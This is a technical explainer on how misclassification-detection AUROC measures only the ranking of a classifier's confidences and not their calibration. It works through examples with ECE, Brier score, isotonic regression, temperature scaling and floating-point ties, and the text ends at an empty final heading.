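# Why AUROC for detecting misclassifications can rate a badly miscalibrated model as perfect

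## Confidence, calibration and the area under the ROC curve

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "fox" for a photograph. Most classifiers also give each prediction a confidence, a number that is higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. Misclassification detection, or failure detection, uses confidence to tell a model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. Researchers usually grade it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is 1 when confidence separates the two groups perfectly and about 0.5 when it carries no information. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can score 1 even if every probability it reports is wrong. A user who reads that model's "0.9" as a 90% chance of being right may make bad decisions as a result.

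### Confidence and correctness

A neural network classifier computes one real number for each class, the logit of that class, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox give softmax values of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.67, the largest of the three values. This is the usual choice of confidence, but others are possible. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) point out in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* that any real-valued score can rank predictions, but only a score between 0 and 1 can be calibrated. Softmax values lie in that range and sum to one by construction, but nothing in the formula ensures that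 predictions with confidence 0.67 are correct 67% of the time.

To evaluate a model's confidences, an evaluator runs the model on examples with known answers and marks each prediction correct or incorrect. After that, the original classes no longer matter. An image classifier with a thousand classes yields a list of confidences, each paired with a mark of correct or incorrect. So does a language model that judges factual claims true or false, which *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) studies. Detecting errors is then a two-class problem, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the classes and confidence as the score that should separate them.

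AUROC for detecting misclassifications is easily confused with the more familiar classification AUROC, which measures how well a model separates two classes of inputs, such as scans with and without a tumour. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) marks the error-detection version with a subscript "f", for failure. The two measures can differ a good deal on the same data. Suppose a model assigns tumour probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to two patients with tumours, assigns 0.2 and 0.1 to two healthy patients, and predicts "tumour" above 0.5. Both ill patients have higher tumour probabilities than both healthy ones, so the classification AUROC is 1. But the model misses the second tumour, and its confidence in that wrong "no tumour" is 0.7. Its three correct predictions have confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Only two of these are above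 0.7, so the AUROC for detecting misclassifications is 2/3.

### From thresholds to pairs

Suppose a model makes ten predictions. Six are correct, with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Four are incorrect, with confidences 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50. The simplest way to use these confidences is to pick a threshold, accept every prediction at or above it and send the rest to a person. Each threshold gives a true positive rate, the share of correct predictions that are accepted, and a false positive rate, the share of incorrect predictions that are accepted.

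| Threshold | Correct predictions accepted | Incorrect predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.75 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.70 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.65 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.60 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.50 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate, on the vertical axis, against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. It starts at the bottom left, where no prediction passes, and ends at the top right, where all of them do. In between it takes one step up for every correct prediction the threshold reaches and one step to the right for every incorrect one. A perfect confidence would put all the upward steps first, so that the curve climbs to the top left corner before it moves right at all. With the ten predictions the curve climbs to 4/6, and the four steps to the right then happen at heights of 4/6,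 5/6, 6/6 and 6/6. Each is a quarter wide, which makes the area

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{4}{6}+\tfrac{5}{6}+\tfrac{6}{6}+\tfrac{6}{6}\right)=\tfrac{21}{24}=0.875$$

The denominator is 24 because six correct and four incorrect predictions form 24 pairs. These pairs divide the square plot into 24 equal cells, one for each pair. A cell lies under the curve exactly when the correct prediction in its pair has the higher confidence, which is true of 21 pairs here. The three exceptions are the correct prediction at 0.70 paired with the error at 0.75, and the correct prediction at 0.60 paired with the errors at 0.75 and 0.65.

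So the area is the chance that a randomly drawn correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. If $C^+$ and $C^-$ stand for those two confidences, and a tie counts as half,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^+ = C^-)$$

The pairwise interpretation entered radiology through Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. In their example, one reader rated 109 CT images, 58 from patients without disease and 51 from patients with it, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". They compared every diseased patient with every healthy one, scoring 1 if the diseased patient had the higher rating, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The total was 2,642 points out of a possible 2,958, an area of 0.893. This is a classification AUROC, since the two groups are kinds of patients.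 With only five ratings, 310 of the pairs were ties, so the way ties are scored affects the area. Hanley and McNeil also remarked that the result depends on the rankings and not on the actual values.

Ranking here means how well ordering predictions by confidence puts correct ones above incorrect ones. Statisticians often call this discrimination, and psychologists who study people's judgements of their own knowledge call it resolution.

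### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with its observed accuracy. In the standard illustration, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, also use, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

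$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single prediction made with a confidence of 0.8 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.8 was the wrong confidence.

The crudest check compares two averages. The ten predictions have a mean confidence of 0.725 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the model is overconfident by 0.125 on the whole. An average can hide a lot, though, since overconfidence in one range may cancel underconfidence in another. The reliability diagram gives a finer picture. To draw one, an analyst sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence and plots the accuracy of each bin against its mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. With five bins of equal width,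 three of which contain predictions, the example looks like this:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 3 | 0.550 | 0.333 | 0.217 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 4 | 0.725 | 0.500 | 0.225 |
| above 0.8, up to 1.0 | 3 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

The model is overconfident in the lower two bins and underconfident in the top one.

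Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number: the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. For $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the accuracy in a bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ its mean confidence. For the ten predictions this comes to 0.3 × 0.217 + 0.4 × 0.225 + 0.3 × 0.100, or 0.185. The figure is larger than the overall gap of 0.125 because the absolute values keep the underconfident bin from offsetting the other two.

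ECE depends on the choice of bins and tends to be too high when each bin holds few predictions, as Brom (2026) notes in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. The ten predictions are an extreme case. Ten bins happen to give 0.185 again, but with twenty bins each prediction is alone in its bin, where the accuracy can only be 0 or 1, and the ECE rises to 0.365 although the model is the same. Real evaluations use thousands of predictions and often 15 bins, which makes the problem smaller.

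The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It goes back to a meteorologist's proposal for grading weather forecasts, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Applied to correctness, it is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if it was not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_i)^2$$

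A lower Brier score is better. A correct prediction at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, while the error at 0.75 adds 0.5625. The ten predictions score 0.186, which is close to the ECE only by coincidence. By comparison, a model that gave all ten a confidence of 0.6 would score 0.24. Many papers, including Brom's, use a different version that sums the squared differences over all the classes, so Brier scores from different sources are not always comparable.

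### The 2016 baseline

The practice of evaluating error detection by AUROC owes much to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The paper proposed a simple detector, the largest softmax probability, for finding a classifier's errors and for finding inputs unlike anything in its training data. It also proposed standard datasets and metrics so that others could try to improve on this baseline.

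Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted a threshold-free measure partly because plain accuracy can make a useless detector look good. A detector sorts predictions into "correct" and "incorrect", and one of those groups is usually far larger. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their classifier got 1.69% of the test images wrong, so a detector that passed every prediction as correct would be right more than 98% of the time and catch no errors. Catching errors requires choosing a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm, which would differ between a hospital and a photo album. Hendrycks and Gimpel had no particular application in mind, and AUROC let them compare detectors across all thresholds without settling that trade-off.

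They did not think AUROC was sufficient, because it is not ideal when one group is much rarer than the other. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged predictions that are errors and recall is the share of errors that the detector flags. On MNIST, the AUROC was 97%, which makes the problem look nearly solved, but the precision-recall area for finding errors was 48%, compared with 1.7% for a random detector.

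On two harder image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 93% and 87%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the mean confidence of the wrong predictions, which was 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. They took these numbers as a sign that a softmax probability is misleading when read on its own. The conclusion is reasonable, but the numbers do not establish it, because a calibrated model that assigned 0.98 to every prediction and was right 98% of the time would also have a mean confidence of 0.98 on its errors. Their test with pure noise is stronger evidence. An MNIST classifier given random pixels still predicted a digit with an average confidence of 91%. However, they never offered the detector as a source of probabilities, and they listed a method that would output the probability that a prediction is correct as a direction for future work.

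In 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* still described the baseline as hard to surpass at spotting unfamiliar inputs. In a large comparison of ways to detect classification failures, Jaeger and colleagues found the same softmax score to be the best method overall, though they judged it by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which also takes the classifier's accuracy into account. AUROC has since been used on newer kinds of model. Brom reports values from 0.80 to 0.96 for models that choose among options written out in text, and treats calibration as a separate property that needs its own measurements. On that view, evaluating any confidence score means checking both whether it puts predictions in the right order and whether its values are right.

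## Why AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences

Applying the same strictly increasing function to all of a model's confidences does not change its AUROC. Such a function can change the values, but it never reverses the order of two confidences or makes two different ones equal. Two examples are halving and squaring every confidence. AUROC stays the same because it is an average over pairs of predictions, and the function preserves the order within each pair. This result does not always apply to two standard methods of recalibration (adjusting confidences after training so that they match observed accuracy).

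### The proof

Suppose a model makes $m$ correct predictions, with confidences $c^+_1, \dots, c^+_m$, and $n$ incorrect ones, with confidences $c^-_1, \dots, c^-_n$. AUROC is the average, over all $mn$ pairs of a correct and an incorrect prediction, of a score $s$ that is 1 if the correct prediction has the higher confidence, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(c^+_i, c^-_j)$$

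Replacing every confidence $c$ with $g(c)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing, does not change any pair's score. If the correct prediction had the higher confidence, it still does, because $a > b$ implies $g(a) > g(b)$, and the pair still scores 1. If the two confidences were equal, they stay equal, and the pair still scores ½. If the correct prediction had the lower confidence, it still does, and the pair still scores 0. The number of pairs also stays the same, so AUROC does not change.

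Song, Li and Liu (2026) give the proof in this form in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, a paper on estimating, while a language model is still reasoning, whether its final answer will be correct. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, use a second proof, based on thresholds, for classification AUROC. For any threshold $t$, the predictions at or above $t$ on the old scale are exactly those at or above $g(t)$ on the new one, so the ROC curve and the area under it don't change.

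A map leaves AUROC unchanged if it is strictly increasing on the confidences that occur, even if it is not strictly increasing elsewhere. Some changes to the order also have no effect. For example, if two correct predictions at 0.95 and 0.90 swap confidences and no incorrect prediction lies between them, every comparison between a correct and an incorrect prediction has the same result. A strictly decreasing map reverses these comparisons, so AUROC becomes one minus its old value.

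### The ten predictions on other scales

The ten predictions from the previous section have an AUROC of 21/24, or 0.875. The map $g(c) = 0.9 + c/10$ compresses their confidences from the range 0.50 to 0.95 into the range 0.950 to 0.995. The correct predictions now have confidences of 0.995, 0.990, 0.985, 0.980, 0.970 and 0.960, and the errors have 0.975, 0.965, 0.955 and 0.950. The same three pairs are in the wrong order and the other 21 are in the right one, so the AUROC is still 0.875.

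The map $g(c) = 2c - 0.9$ is also strictly increasing, but it spreads the same ten confidences out between 0.1 and 1.0. The table compares the three versions, which all have an accuracy of 0.6. ECE is computed from five equal bins as before.

| Confidence | AUROC | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ (original) | 0.875 | 0.725 | 0.185 | 0.186 |
| $0.9 + c/10$ | 0.875 | 0.9725 | 0.3725 | 0.370 |
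| $2c - 0.9$ | 0.875 | 0.55 | 0.130 | 0.145 |

The first map nearly doubles the Brier score, and the four errors account for almost all of the new total because each now has a confidence of at least 0.95. The second map lowers the Brier score by about a fifth. Song and colleagues point out that, in general, a strictly increasing map can raise the Brier score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on where it puts the values relative to the outcomes. The argument also applies to a model with an AUROC of 1.

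Someone who uses the confidences would quickly notice the difference. A rule that accepts every prediction at 0.80 or above accepts four of the original ten, all correct. On the squeezed scale, the same rule accepts all ten, including the four errors. To accept only the original four again, the user would have to know about the map and raise the threshold to 0.98.

The proof also limits what recalibration can repair. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package from Meta for checking whether an easily measured quantity can stand in for one that is hard to measure. For miscalibration, the package offers Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the outcomes, or isotonic regression. For poor ranking, it offers no adjustment and recommends replacing the quantity or retraining the model behind it. It follows from the proof that Platt scaling of a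 single score cannot improve the ranking, because a rising logistic curve is strictly increasing. The same argument does not fully apply to isotonic regression.

### Ties

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function of confidence that best fits the observed outcomes. This function may have flat stretches, and all predictions on the same stretch receive the same new confidence. A function with flat stretches is not strictly increasing, so the proof does not apply to it.

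To fit it to the ten predictions, sort them from the lowest confidence to the highest and write 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each error:

$$0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1$$

Wherever a value is larger than the next one, the method merges the two into a block and gives both their average, and it continues until the sequence never falls. The 1 and 0 at confidences 0.60 and 0.65 become ½ and ½. So do the 1 and 0 at 0.70 and 0.75. The result is

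$$0,\ 0,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1$$

On these ten points the new confidences are perfectly calibrated. None of the predictions at 0 are correct, half of those at 0.5 are, and all of those at 1 are. AUROC has also gone up, to 22/24, or 0.917, because 20 of the 24 pairs are in the right order and each of the four ties counts as half.

The gain comes entirely from the four tied pairs, which match each of the correct predictions at 0.60 and 0.70 with each of the errors at 0.65 and 0.75. Before the recalibration, one of these pairs was in the right order and three were in the wrong order, for a total of 1 point. As ties, they are worth 2 points. The recalibration used the known answers to find a range where the order was mostly wrong, then made the confidences in that range equal. It added no new information about the ten inputs.

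On the data used for fitting, isotonic regression merges confidences only where doing so cannot lower AUROC. On new data, AUROC can fall. If a new correct prediction arrives at 0.74 and a new error at 0.66, the original confidences order them correctly, but the fitted function maps both to 0.5, so the pair earns half a point instead of one. According to Martin-Maroto and colleagues, this effect on AUROC is typically small. They also point out that a top block containing only correct predictions gets a value of exactly 1, which means certainty, and in the example this took only four correct predictions in a row.

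Ties can appear without any recalibration, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Let $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ be the gaps between the largest logit and each of the others. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential gives the confidence as

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_k e^{-\delta_k}}$$

With a single rival, a gap of 18 gives a confidence about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ below 1, and a gap of 25 gives one about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ below 1. The second prediction is much more confident, but the usual 32-bit number format rounds both confidences to exactly 1. This rounding begins at a gap of roughly 8 in 16-bit arithmetic, 17 in 32-bit and 37 in 64-bit.

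Jaeger and colleagues ran into this problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space and the AUROC of the softmax confidence dropped. Going back to 32 bits did not fully solve it. The table gives some of their results as percentages. The vision transformer is a large pretrained image classifier, and the convolutional network is a smaller and less accurate one.

| Classifier and test images | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
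|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 69.30 | 85.85 | 94.90 |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 72.65 | 88.88 | 94.35 |
| Vision transformer, SVHN | 68.75 | 83.55 | 88.14 |
| Vision transformer, iWildCam | 75.97 | 80.35 | 80.38 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 91.98 | 93.73 | 93.73 |

In each row, the classifier and its predictions are the same, and only the precision of the softmax differs. On CIFAR-10 the vision transformer is 98.76% accurate and so confident that rounding affected 82% of its softmax values at 32 bits, compared with about 1% for the convolutional network. Most pairs were in the right order before rounding, so turning them into ties reduces the AUROC overall. At 32 bits, the convolutional network therefore appears to rank its CIFAR-10 predictions much better than the vision transformer does, but at 64 bits it ranks them slightly worse.

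Jaeger and colleagues recommend either converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax or applying temperature scaling first, which shrinks the gaps. Another option is to skip the softmax and rank predictions by $-\log \sum_k e^{-\delta_k}$. This is the logarithm of the odds $c/(1-c)$, so it ranks predictions in the same order as the exact softmax confidence, but high values don't all round to 1. The 64-bit softmax also keeps this order, except among the few values that still round to 1, while temperature scaling may change it.

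### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one constant, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidences and a temperature below 1 raises them. The largest logit remains the largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) points out that temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within each input but can change the order of confidences across inputs, which is the order AUROC depends on.

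With the temperature included, the confidence is

$$c(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_k e^{-\delta_k / T}}$$

Suppose a model classifies two inputs into three classes. On input A, the predicted class leads both other classes by 2. On input B, it leads one by 1.5 and the other by 10.

| Input | Gaps to rivals | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 2 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
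| B | 1.5 and 10 | 0.818 | 0.953 |

At temperature 1, B has higher confidence than A because it has only one strong competing class, while A has two. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 effectively doubles the gaps between logits. The size of the smallest gap then matters more than the number of competing classes, so A has the higher confidence. The two confidences are equal at a temperature of about 0.72. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 therefore corrects the order of this pair if A is correct and B is wrong, but makes it wrong if B is correct and A is wrong, because the formula does not depend on which prediction is correct.

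At very low temperatures, the order depends only on the top logit's lead over the second-highest logit, which is 2 for A and 1.5 for B. At very high temperatures, it depends on the top logit's average lead over all the others, which is 2 for A and 5.75 for B. At temperatures in between, it depends on a mixture of the two. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes. One image, with class probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, ranks second in confidence at temperature 1, first at 0.3 and last at 3. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) argues that this creates a problem for comparisons. Researchers can make a softmax confidence look better or worse at separating correct from incorrect predictions just by rescaling the logits, without changing accuracy, and no scale between the two extremes is the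 natural one to use.

None of this contradicts the proof, which applies only when the new confidence is a function of the old confidence alone. With three or more classes it is not, because two inputs can have the same confidence at temperature 1 and different confidences at temperature 0.5.

With two classes, the top class has only one rival, so each input has a single gap $\delta$. The confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-\delta/T})$, which rises with $\delta$ at every temperature, so the order of the inputs by confidence always matches their order by gap. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves the corresponding result for its own two-class scores. Temperature scaling raises the odds $c/(1-c)$ of the old confidence $c$ to the power $1/T$, which is a strictly increasing map.

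Some recalibration methods also add a constant, called a bias term, to the logit of one class, for instance because the model predicts that class too rarely. This can change the order of the confidences. Let $x$ be the logit of "tumour" minus the logit of "no tumour", so that the model predicts "tumour" when $x$ is positive. One scan has $x = 1$, which gives a prediction of "tumour" with a confidence of 0.731. Another has $x = -1.5$, which gives "no tumour" with a confidence of 0.818. Adding 0.5 to both values changes them to 1.5 and −1. The predictions stay the same, but the confidences become 0.818 and 0.731, so their order is reversed. The constant raises the confidence of every "tumour" prediction and lowers the confidence of every "no tumour" prediction that doesn't flip. A scan at $x = -0.2$ would flip to "tumour", which would change the set of errors to be detected.

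The classification AUROC, by contrast, stays the same, because it ranks the scans by $x$ itself, and adding a constant to $x$ doesn't change their order. So a claim that Platt scaling preserves "the AUC" can be true of the classification AUROC but false of the AUROC for detecting misclassifications. Platt scaling preserves the latter if it applies the same strictly increasing function to the confidence in the predicted class for every prediction.

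Even the classification AUROC can change when there are more than two classes. Martin-Maroto and colleagues describe a common procedure, used by the software library scikit-learn, that fits a separate curve for each class and then divides the results by their sum so they add up to one. After the division, the value for one class depends on the scores of all the others, so the proof fails for the same reason as with temperature scaling.

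In 2023, Galil and colleagues measured how much temperature scaling reorders the predictions of real models, using 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a photo collection with a thousand classes. They fitted each classifier's temperature on 5,000 images from the validation set and tested on the remaining 45,000. AUROC improved for most of the models, and they described the benefit as consistent and large, although some models got worse. Models that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while models with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. They found no such pattern for ECE, which temperature scaling is supposed to improve but occasionally made worse.

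They did not explain the pattern. One possible explanation is that the lead over the closest rival better indicates whether a prediction is correct than the average lead over 999 rivals, most of which are irrelevant to a given photo. A temperature below 1 gives more weight to the closest rival, and a temperature above 1 gives more weight to the rest. If that is right, the improvement in AUROC is a side effect of fitting the temperature to make the probabilities more accurate. Whether this helps or harms the order depends on whether the fitted temperature is below or above 1.

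Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They studied classifiers that may decline to answer, and measured how far accuracy on the answered inputs falls short of what a perfect ordering would achieve. On image and language data, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. They argue that methods of this kind rarely change the order, and that improving it requires methods that use more information about the input than its confidence. Temperature scaling can also swap two inputs only if their confidences are fairly similar and their remaining probability is spread differently over the other classes, so its effect on the order should vary between models and datasets. The 523 classifiers are the broader sample, but they all come from one dataset with an unusually large number of classes.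 For a new model, it is safest to measure AUROC before and after temperature scaling.

### Distortions that differ between groups

The proof also requires applying the same map to every prediction. Suppose a model answers questions from two datasets. On dataset 1, every correct answer has confidence 0.9 and every error has 0.8. On dataset 2, every correct answer has 0.6 and every error has 0.5. AUROC is 1 on each dataset, so the average is also 1.

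Now pool the datasets, with equally many correct answers from each and equally many errors from each. A random pair of a correct answer and an error is equally likely to be any of four combinations:

| Correct answer from | Error from | Confidences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | Dataset 1 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 1 |
| Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Dataset 2 | Dataset 1 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0 |
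| Dataset 2 | Dataset 2 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 1 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.75. The confidences on dataset 2 are 0.3 lower than those on dataset 1, and adding 0.3 to them would raise the pooled AUROC to 1. Subtracting 0.3 from every confidence on dataset 2 preserves their order, so it cannot change the AUROC on that dataset alone. It does change how they rank against the confidences on dataset 1, which affects the pooled AUROC but not the average of the per-dataset AUROCs.

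How far the pooled AUROC falls depends on how many correct answers and errors each dataset contributes. If the model gets 50 of 100 questions right on dataset 1 and 90 of 100 on dataset 2, it is more confident where it is less accurate. The losing combination, a correct answer on dataset 2 and an error on dataset 1, then makes up 90/140 × 50/60, or 54%, of all pairs. The pooled AUROC is 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from random confidences, even though the model separates its errors perfectly on each dataset. If the accuracies are swapped, the losing combination makes up only 6% of the pairs and the pooled AUROC is 0.94.

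Pooling datasets can also inflate a model's AUROC. Suppose a model gives every answer on dataset 1 a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 of 100 right, and gives every answer on dataset 2 a confidence of 0.5 and gets 50 of 100 right. Within each dataset the confidences are all tied, so AUROC is 0.5. The pooled AUROC is 0.74 because the confidences are higher on the easier dataset, even though they don't separate right answers from wrong ones within either dataset.

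Checking subgroups separately is good practice. Darmon and colleagues built their package to do so because a measure can be acceptable overall but poor for a particular group. The first example shows the reverse, with an AUROC that is acceptable on each dataset but poor when the two are pooled. The per-dataset AUROCs matter more if each dataset will have its own threshold. If a single threshold will cover both, the pooled AUROC matters more, provided that the mix of questions resembles the mix in actual use. In the first example, a common threshold of 0.7 would accept every error on dataset 1 and reject every correct answer on dataset 2.

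## Perfect AUROC with wrong probabilities: worked cases

Galil and colleagues use two imaginary models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level to compare several ways of scoring confidence. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who acts only on B's predictions at 0.6 never acts on a wrong one. But 0.6 is the wrong probability for those predictions, because they are always correct.

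### The investment example

Model A assigns the same confidence to all its predictions, so every pair of a correct and an incorrect prediction is a tie, and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B assigns higher confidence to the correct prediction in every such pair, so its AUROC is 1.

ECE reverses the verdict. Model A's predictions all fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so its ECE is 0. Model B's predictions fall into two bins. At 0.6 the accuracy is 1, and at 0.4 it is 0, so both gaps are 0.4:

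$$\text{ECE}_B = 0.4 \times |1 - 0.6| + 0.6 \times |0 - 0.4| = 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40$$

Model B is underconfident when it is right and overconfident when it is wrong.

Two other common measures use the probabilities of all three classes. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true class. The multiclass version of the Brier score sums the squared differences over all three classes, with an outcome of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Both depend on how a model spreads its remaining probability over the two classes it did not predict. The published scores match an even split:

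| Case | Share of predictions | Predicted class | Each other class | $-\ln p$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.004 |
| A, wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 3.689 | 1.854 |
| B, correct | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.511 | 0.240 |
| B, wrong | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.740 |

When Model B is wrong, for example, its squared error is 0.4² for the class it predicted, 0.7² for the true class and 0.3² for the third, which add up to 0.74. Weighting each row by its share gives Model A an NLL of 0.23 and a Brier score of 0.096, and Model B an NLL of 0.93 and a Brier score of 0.54.

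The even split matters most for Model A's NLL. If A assigned all of its remaining 0.05 to the true class whenever it was wrong, its NLL would fall to 0.20. If it assigned almost none of it to the true class, its NLL could be arbitrarily high. Its AUROC and ECE would not change, since they use only the confidence in the predicted class.

The last measure in the example is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs a model answers when it may abstain, starting with the ones it is most confident about, and selective risk is its error rate on those. AURC is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. Model A's risk is 0.05 at every coverage, and so is its AURC. Model B makes no errors up to a coverage of 0.4, and beyond that it answers only questions it gets wrong. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation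 for Deep Neural Classifiers*, derived a formula for any model that ranks perfectly and has error rate $e$:

$$\text{AURC} \approx \int_{1-e}^{1} \frac{c-(1-e)}{c}\,dc = e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

At coverage $c$, the model has answered every question it gets right, which is a fraction $1-e$ of all questions, and the rest of its answers are errors. With $e = 0.6$, the formula gives 0.233.

Galil and colleagues report 0.12 instead, which appears to be a mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the AURC of perfect rankings with error rates of 80% and 20% as 0.482 and 0.022, close to the formula's 0.478 and 0.021. Different ways of handling ties do not explain the discrepancy. Jaeger and colleagues' published code draws a straight line between distinct confidence levels, which would give Model B about 0.18. Model A has the lower AURC in any case.

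| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| NLL | 0.23 | 0.93 | A |
| Multiclass Brier score | 0.096 | 0.54 | A |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.233 | A |

Galil and colleagues present the example as a failure of the four measures that rank Model A higher, because none of them reflects how useful B's confidences are to an investor who can abstain. But the example equally shows that AUROC does not measure calibration, since Model B would have the same AUROC if its two confidences were 1 and 0, which would be perfectly calibrated, or 0.02 and 0.01.

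### Errors at 99% confidence

Model B's errors at least have low confidence. A more dangerous model would be right 90% of the time, with a confidence of 0.999 when it is right and 0.99 when it is wrong. Its AUROC would also be 1. Taken literally, these confidences imply about two errors in 1,000 predictions, but the model would make 100.

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that a wrong answer is far more dangerous when it comes with certainty, because people tend to act on confident answers and double-check hesitant ones. They add that when AI agents are chained, each taking the previous one's output as input, an overconfident error passes straight into the later steps. A user who knew about the gap between 0.99 and 0.999 could catch every error this model makes, but a user who saw only the 0.99 would have no reason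 to check. Real models also make errors this confident, although they do not rank their answers this well. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on medical exam questions and found that the ten most confident errors had probabilities between 0.967 and 0.999.

The model's ECE is only a mild warning. With 10 or 15 equal bins, all the predictions fall in the top bin, where the mean confidence is 0.9981 and the accuracy is 0.9. This gives an ECE of 0.098, about a quarter of Model B's. It is low because errors are rare and ECE weights every prediction equally. If the model were right 99% of the time with the same two confidences, its ECE would be about 0.01, which most evaluators would consider excellent, even though the model would still give every error a confidence of 0.99.

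The Brier score for correctness is also 0.098. A model with the same accuracy that gave every prediction a confidence of 0.9 would score slightly better, at 0.09, even though its confidences could not separate errors from correct predictions.

### How wrong the probabilities can be

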